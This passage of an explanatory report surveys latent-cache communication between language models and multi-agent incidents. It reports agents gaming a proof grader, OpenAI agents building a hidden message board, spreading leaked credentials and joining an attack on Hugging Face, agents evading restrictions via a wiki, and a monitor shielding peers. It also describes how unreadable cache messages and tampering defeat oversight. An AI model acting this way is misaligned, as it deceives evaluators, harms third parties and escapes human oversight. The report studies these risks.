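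| Latent Cache Flow, nine layers | 45.7 | 54.7 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 13 MB |

The smaller translator did at least as well as the larger one, and its advantage is statistically clear on MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro. These sizes describe the translator, which a developer installs once, and don't measure how much data each message contains. More internal capacity did not always help either, since compressing each token into 256 numbers gave the best average, while 64 and 512 both did worse.

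These are very small models with low scores, and both had already received the question. Part of the gain may come from the translator learning to answer such questions during training, rather than from information the sender supplied.

A system with many different models would also need many translators. Khare notes that the number grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models that all send messages to one another form 90 ordered pairs, which would require 86 gigabytes of Cache-to-Cache fusers of this size. Khare's own alternative, CacheFuse, needs no training but works only if the two caches have the same shape. It mixes them number by number:

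fused cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

With θ at 0.5, each fused number is the average of the two originals.

### A summary for a receiver that has read something else

Cache-to-Cache and the basic version of Latent Cache Flow match the two caches token by token, so both models must read the same text. In most of the teams in earlier sections, each agent had read something different. Rossi and colleagues therefore built an extension called LCF-X:

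1. The sender reads its own text, and the system divides the cache into blocks, such as one for each paragraph.
2. At each layer, a learned query picks out what to keep from each block and produces one summary key and value for each head.
3. A second query combines the block summaries into a single summary for the whole text.
4. The translator uses this summary to update every position in the receiver's cache.

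The summary has the same size however long the sender's text was.

To test LCF-X, Rossi and colleagues used 5,899 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. The researchers split these paragraphs evenly between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so that each copy received one of the two with evidence.

| What the receiver gets | Exactly right | Time to first token | Time to full answer |
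|---|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 14.5% | 14 ms | 104 ms |
| All ten paragraphs | 16.8% | 18 ms | 117 ms |
| Five paragraphs and a text message of up to 200 tokens | 20.5% | 410 ms | 502 ms |
| Five paragraphs and an LCF-X summary | 25.3% | 48 ms | 94 ms |

The reported 8.5-fold speed-up (410 / 48) applies to the time until the receiver writes its first token. The complete answer arrived 5.3 times sooner. This gap can be much larger when answers are long. CacheFuse produced the first token up to 12.2 times sooner than text did, but in that test the complete answer arrived only 1.5 times sooner.

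Surprisingly, the receiver did better with half the paragraphs and a message than with all ten. Rossi and colleagues had trained LCF-X on about 70,000 HotpotQA questions, whereas the agents that used text had no such training. The translator may therefore have led the receiver to give short answers in the format the test requires. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from the transfer of information. Sending summaries of unrelated paragraphs through the same trained translator would help separate the two.

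In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, a rival group (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended LCF-X to models of different shapes and tested it more widely, on five sets of questions and nine pairings of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. LCF-X averaged 49.8, compared with 48.9 for text and 52.4 for the group's own system, XKV, which also takes account of what the receiver has already read. Text did slightly better than LCF-X when Qwen wrote to Gemma. XKV was 6.8 times as fast as text from start to finish, so speed is the more convincing advantage of both systems.

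### Would any message have helped?

Some researchers doubt that internal states convey more than words. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a controlled study by Markus Wenzel from the same year, in which sending internal states matched text but never exceeded it. We would expect this if the text already contained everything relevant. Many of the published gains from sending internal states come from comparisons with limited text, such as 200 tokens from a very small model or, in Khare's tests, a one-sentence hint.

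Khare's results are mixed even against that hint. CacheFuse did better than text on all four tests in three pairings of Qwen3 models, but worse on all four when Qwen3-4B sent messages to Qwen3-8B. The main comparison is also biased towards CacheFuse, because it uses the value of θ that scored best on each test.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, asked whether a gain in accuracy comes from the content of the message at all. They tested LatentMAS with four kinds of message: none, the right one, one that the sender had produced for a different problem, and one that the receiver had produced itself with the same amount of computation. The receiver's instructions and everything else stayed the same. They could then split the overall effect in two:

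overall effect = (other problem's message − no message) + (right message − other problem's message)

Each term is the receiver's score with that message. The table gives effects in percentage points. MATH-500 is a set of harder maths problems.

| Model and test | Overall effect | Effect of another problem's message | Added by the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
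| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |

On MATH-500, more than half of a large gain remained when the message was about a different problem, so that part cannot come from information about the problem at hand. It might come from general hints about how to solve such problems or from the additional cache entries. On GSM8K, two opposing effects nearly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the messages did nothing.

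A message from another problem can mislead the receiver, so it is not a neutral baseline. On GSM8K, the right message added 5.2 points, which did not quite offset the harm of having any message. The Qwen3-8B result is also weak evidence, because it rests on 60 problems and a 2.3-point difference is between one and two of them. If messages that the receiver produced itself work as well as the sender's, the content may be useful, but the team did not need a second agent to supply it.

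### Adding to a cache or replacing it

Deng and colleagues designed a task in which the receiver needs help to find the answer. The sender reads a passage, and the receiver reads the same passage with the answer blanked out. Both are copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This table gives the share of 200 questions that the receiver got right.

| What the receiver can use | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Blanked-out passage only | 18.0% |
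| Keys swapped for the most similar ones from other texts | 0.0% |
| Its own cache and the sender's, without training | 55.5% |
| Its own cache and the sender's, after training | 69.5% |
| The same, but the sender's passage also lacks the answer | 20.0% |
| Complete passage | 66.5% |

In the most important control, the row where the sender's passage lacks the answer, the trained receiver did about as well as guessing, so its high score did depend on what the sender had read. Deng and colleagues also gave it caches from unrelated passages, which did not help. In another of their experiments, on a different kind of internal state, a similar mismatch test exposed a false success. A trained system had scored 67.7 per cent, but it still scored 30 per cent when given material from the wrong question, well above the 19 per cent expected with no useful message.

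The researchers conclude that a receiver should keep its own cache and consult the sender's alongside it, because keys compete for weight and a small error in one can change what the model retrieves. Suppose a query scores the right token at 10 and a wrong one at 9. Under the standard softmax formula, the right token gets 73 per cent of the weight. If a small error in the right token's key lowers its score to 8.5, it gets only 38 per cent, and the model retrieves mostly the wrong content.

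*Activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, do not compete in this way. On questions that the receiver could answer from the complete passage, replacing its activations at the blank with the sender's scored 74.2 per cent, while adding the two together scored 43.8 per cent. But the researchers had to tell the program where the blank was and which layer to use, and agents in a real team would not know either.

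The rule may not hold for all caches. In Khare's tests, both models read the same question. Qwen3-4B scored 87.0 per cent on ARC-Challenge with its own cache and 83.5 per cent with its cache entirely replaced by that of Qwen3-8B. Replacing Qwen3-8B's cache with that of Qwen3-4B cut the larger model's score from 91.2 to 39.2 per cent. LatentMAS already follows the rule, because each agent adds to the cache it receives.

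Deng and colleagues found that compatibility between models was limited. A receiver trained to read caches from copies of itself did equally well with caches from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, scoring 55 per cent when one cache in four was useful. With caches from versions specialised for programming and maths, it scored 13 and 10 per cent, below its score with no cache. Caches from GPT-Neo, another family of models, also failed. The translators by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues work across families, but they needed far more training.

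Adding more senders also made the task harder. As the number of caches rose from one to eight, with the answer in only one of them, the untrained receiver's score fell from 55.5 to 7.0 per cent and the trained receiver's from 78.5 to 39.5 per cent. Receivers could miss an answer they had been sent, just as some agents in earlier tests failed to use a complete message.

### Messages that people cannot read

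Many of the findings in earlier sections came from reading agents' messages. Khatua and colleagues saw that two programmers had announced contradictory defaults, and Zarov and colleagues saw that agents had considered alerting a human. In LatentMAS, the planner, critic and refiner write nothing, and only the final answer is in words. If that answer is wrong or harmful, an overseer cannot find out which agent caused the problem by reading their messages.

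*Beyond tokens* calls readability the decisive advantage of text. It reports that developers have largely compromised by using text for answers and justifications that people need to check, and internal states for the intermediate steps. But many of the failures in CooperBench and the warnings in Avalon's reasoning occurred in those intermediate steps.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that messages people cannot read may still contain sensitive information. For example, an agent that has seen a patient's medical record could pass on parts of it without anyone noticing.

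Tampering with a cache is also hard to detect. A person can often spot a suspicious instruction in a text message, and a filter can search for one, but neither method works on the millions of numbers in a cache. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) describes earlier research in which small changes to a cache during a handoff made the next agents perform worse without visibly changing the text at that point.

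KVMARK addresses this by having each agent add a faint secret pattern to its cache, which a checking program looks for at each handoff. If someone changes the cache, the pattern no longer matches. Beheshti and Xu, who developed KVMARK, report that the program recognised the pattern in all 1,500 handoffs they tested, with no false positives, and that the pattern did not measurably reduce accuracy. A valid pattern shows only that a cache came from the expected agent and that nobody has changed it since. An agent that an attacker controls might still mark a harmful cache with its own key.

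Operators can log the internal states that agents send, and a defender of latent communication could argue that operators can also decode them into words. But a million tokens of cache from a model like Qwen3-8B take up 147 gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes for text. An operator could save space by recording only what each agent read and recomputing the states when needed. That would preserve the evidence for an investigation, but the investigator would still have to interpret the states.

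Messages are easiest to decode when they consist mostly of selected source text. The token IDs in a CacheBack message convert directly back into words, though the sender's silent reasoning does not. For other messages, Zhang and Emu propose testing whether a program can determine from the message if the sender's own answer was correct. Such a test can reveal one property that someone chose to look for, and swapping messages can show whether the content matters, but neither produces a transcript. To find out whether agents are planning something harmful, an overseer would need a decoder that also reveals content nobody thought to test for, and these experiments do not provide one.

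Agents could instead send the cache with a short text for people to read, as in a system by Brito and Baquero that Beheshti and Xu describe. Because the text and the cache travel separately, an attacker can alter the cache without changing the text, and an overseer who reads only the text would not notice. Even without an attacker, the text may omit something in the cache that influences the receiver.

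## How cheating and warnings spread over a shared message board

Messages in plain language help an overseer only if somebody reads them in time. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents wrote to one another in English over channels the researchers had set up. Some agents used the channels to pass on a way of cheating, and others to warn their peers. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026).

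All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the technology site tbreak, they had the same core instructions, which described them as peers at a scientific conference, and differed only in a randomly assigned mathematical persona. They had to prove 71 statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Some were easy exercises and others were conjectures nobody had proved, so even a good group might never have finished honestly.

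As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, explains, the agents had three ways to share information:

- *A public message board*, where they could post findings, questions and solutions.
- *Direct messages* from one agent to another.
- *A shared library.* Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system copied it here for everyone to study.

They could also report bugs and complaints through a feedback tool, which they believed reached the organisers. Nobody read the reports until the run was over.

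The instructions required genuine proofs and stated that attempts to bypass the checks would earn no credit. Only the grader enforced this, and its checks were not thorough enough to catch every false proof. The first accepted proof closed the problem to everyone else.

### Thirty-four problems in 27 minutes

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, about one every minute and a half. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a way to get credit without solving the problem. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems, one every 48 seconds.

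Other agents could learn Prover-theta's cheating method without being told about it. The grader accepted its false proofs and the system put them in the library, where other agents were looking for useful techniques. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how some of these agents worked out the method and wrote it into their own notes. The method later spread by direct message too.

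Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Cheated despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat, and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs and never noticed the cheating |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 (63 per cent) refused to use it. The other 62 agents never had to choose, so we do not know what they would have done.

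The converts' notes help explain why they changed their minds. One had been afraid of losing all credit, but after seeing the grader accept its peers' false proofs, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to compete honestly and kept losing problems to cheaters. If an agent has spent 20 minutes on a proof that needs 30 and a cheater submits a false one, the problem closes and the 20 minutes are wasted. Every problem lost this way also left fewer for the honest agents, which gave them more reason to hurry.

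Some agents both cheated and tried to stop the cheating. Clark names two converts that sent the organisers suggestions for closing the loophole.

### Warnings that nobody could act on

After losing on a difficult problem, one whistleblower, prover-beta, looked up the winning proof in the library and saw that it proved nothing. It told three peers by direct message, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving until the organisers restored fair conditions.

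Another agent, prover-rho, tested the loophole privately and did not use it. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the agent then warned everyone on the public board, filed a bug report and left the simulation. It wrote that cheaters had already "solved" all the problems, so the warning came too late to save any of them. Others asked the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed stricter checks that a submission really proved the original statement.

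None of this stopped the cheating, which ended only when there were no problems left. The channels spread cheats more easily than warnings, because a false proof entered the library automatically, with the grader's approval, in a form that other agents could copy and test. A warning was only one agent's claim that the grader was wrong, and other agents had to notice and believe it before it could have any effect.

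Even an agent that believed a warning could not remove a false proof, block another agent or reopen a problem. In Agensh, by contrast, agents reviewing faulty code could withhold their approval until its author fixed it. Complaints on the message board went unread, whereas Avalon's agents could reach human evaluators but gradually stopped contacting them.

A detailed warning can also help cheaters. Prover-rho's public post named the kind of trick involved, which would help honest agents recognise false proofs but would also help others find the trick. The post probably did no harm here, because there were no problems left to claim.

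### What one experiment can show

The experiment shows that copies of the same model with nearly the same instructions can split into opposing camps, and that a cheat can spread faster than a person is likely to react. It does not show how often either will happen.

Both tbreak and The Next Web report that the pattern recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But neither gives the number of runs or says how much the size of each group varied. They also mention no control group, such as agents without a library or with a better grader.

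The 100 agents are not 100 independent observations either, because each agent's actions depended on what the others had already put in the library. If prover-beta had looked there ten minutes earlier, or prover-theta had never got stuck, the numbers could have been very different.

We also cannot separate the effect of the channels from that of the rules. The agents that switched to cheating had seen that it worked, but they were also losing problems to agents that cheated. If several agents could have earned credit for the same problem, the library would still have spread the cheat, but the honest agents would have had less reason to adopt it.

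Some of the objections may have come from agents that thought the organisers were testing them. Prover-phi wrote that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct, but it also reports that the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating. Whether or not the guess was right, an agent that suspects a test may be more likely to protest.

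Paglieri and colleagues reject the view that the grader simply needed fixing. They argue that patching such checks becomes a contest that favors cheaters, who are faster and more persistent. That may be true of work that is hard to check, such as a research report. It is less convincing for formal proofs, because Lean is designed to let a computer check them, and a stricter grader would probably have prevented this cheating.

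### The board that OpenAI's agents built

Two months before DeepMind gave its agents a message board, agents at OpenAI made one for themselves, although the company meant each of them to work alone on a computer security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the OpenAI agents used their board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group.

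About 1,200 agents used the board, which they had improvised from a system for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

As in DeepMind's experiment, the first agents to look for a way to cheat were stuck, usually because they had been given an impossible task by mistake. Within a few hours of the first post, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Many early messages were questions and requests. Later, most shared information and ideas, and agents that happened to have the same task formed teams.

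One agent became a major coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to others. It reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and that agents might duplicate each other's work. In its active periods, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, so it never controlled the group as the lead agents in earlier sections did. Other coordinators became more active during the attack.

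Agents that accepted assignments often split them up and passed parts on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

The agents also developed labels such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to avoid interfering with one another's work. These resemble the CLAIM notes in Agensh, but Agensh's designers wrote the rules in advance. The labels did not always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict.

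Some agents took on experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent working alone could not have divided the risk, because it would have had no use for the result if the experiment ended its run.

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But by 13 July, the agents hadn't found the general-purpose cheat they were looking for, and the investigators could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable, so the more detailed estimates are uncertain.

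### False beliefs and false accusations

The agents did much of this work because they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. They seem to have got this idea from a paper about the test. They soon had a way to produce the required answers, and according to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the program would have accepted the answers as they were.

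The first agent on the board passed the false belief to the future coordinator about ten hours after the board began. METR estimates that efforts to get round this imaginary check made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began early on 11 July. Some agents may have formed the same belief by reading the paper themselves, so we cannot say how many got it from a message. Hundreds of agents could compare notes, but they did not correct the belief.

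Private information spread just as easily. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the board, where any of the other agents could see them.

An accusation can spread without evidence too. In AI Digest's informal experiment *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, agents could vote to exclude suspected saboteurs for a day. GPT-5 had technical problems and was unusually quiet, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found a hidden pattern in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent accepted this claim, and the vote to exclude GPT-5 was unanimous, although GPT-5 was innocent.

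We can't tell from that one episode how often such mistakes happen, but it shows a danger in giving agents the powers that DeepMind's whistleblowers lacked. An agent with the power to remove false proofs can also remove a genuine one by mistake, and its peers may go along with it.

### Open channels or fewer channels

Paglieri and colleagues want developers to give agents "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. They argue that agents without official channels will build hidden ones. They also recommend penalties that rise with repeat offences, ways to settle disputes, and a say for agents in the rules. These ideas come from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources.

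The OpenAI message board supports the first part of this argument, and so does an earlier incident that Clark describes. In mid-June 2026, agents that were only supposed to read the internet found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. They said they came from OpenAI, and outside researchers counted 18,000 posts in which the agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, so closing a channel can reduce activity on that channel, but the board used in the Hugging Face attack appeared about three weeks later.

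These cases show that a ban on communication can fail, but not that an official channel would have kept the agents off a hidden one. The agents that cheated in DeepMind's experiment shared their method through official direct messages. This gives the idea some support, though the experiment had no group without channels for comparison.

Open channels may also make it easier for agents to object. Almost a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected, whereas on OpenAI's hidden board, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. But the two groups ran on different models and had different tasks. Many agents had also found the hidden board while looking for a way to cheat, so agents inclined to object may never have reached it.

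The alternative is to keep agents apart or limit the size of their groups. The main advantage is that one agent's discovery reaches few others. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a loophole. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and in a group of ten it is about 10 per cent. If a developer runs ten separate groups of ten, the overall chance is still 63 per cent, but a discovery can reach only nine other agents instead of 99. Splitting agents into smaller groups therefore limits how far a cheat spreads without making it less likely that someone will find one, and it limits how far warnings spread too.

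Another argument for restriction is that people may not be able to monitor large groups of agents properly. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND, quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, says the capabilities of such groups are "already out ahead of our ability to monitor, supervise and evaluate" them. David Krueger, whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares agents that escape their restrictions to prisoners without handcuffs, who can cooperate and contact allies outside. Neither proposes a specific limit on messages or group size in the article.

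The timings support Chessen's concern. A person who checked the feedback tool once an hour could have missed DeepMind's entire outbreak. OpenAI's agents sent an average of about nine messages and files a minute for five days, and METR estimates that its investigation used $400,000 worth of computing credits. Keeping up with such a group would probably require another AI system as the monitor. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports researchers' warning that an AI monitor might protect its peers by not reporting their failures, although critics suspect that the experiment's design produced this result. Monitoring also becomes much harder if agents exchange internal states that people cannot read.

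Limiting group size may reduce performance only slightly where ten agents do nearly as well as 100, as in Anthropic's tests. The loss could be greater where speed matters. Understanding AI points out that a large group might run AI experiments sooner and so help produce a better model, even though its members become no more capable. Companies that hope to gain from this have a reason to resist such limits.

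Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects that balancing cooperation against its risks will be difficult. He also warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, so testing them one at a time would not show how much contact to allow.

Developers can set different rules for different channels. In DeepMind's experiment, the cheat spread mainly through the library, while the whistleblowers sent their warnings through messages and the public board. A second check before each proof entered the library could have slowed the cheating without blocking the warnings. It would also have delayed genuine proofs, and the whistleblowers could have examined only the false proofs that passed the check.
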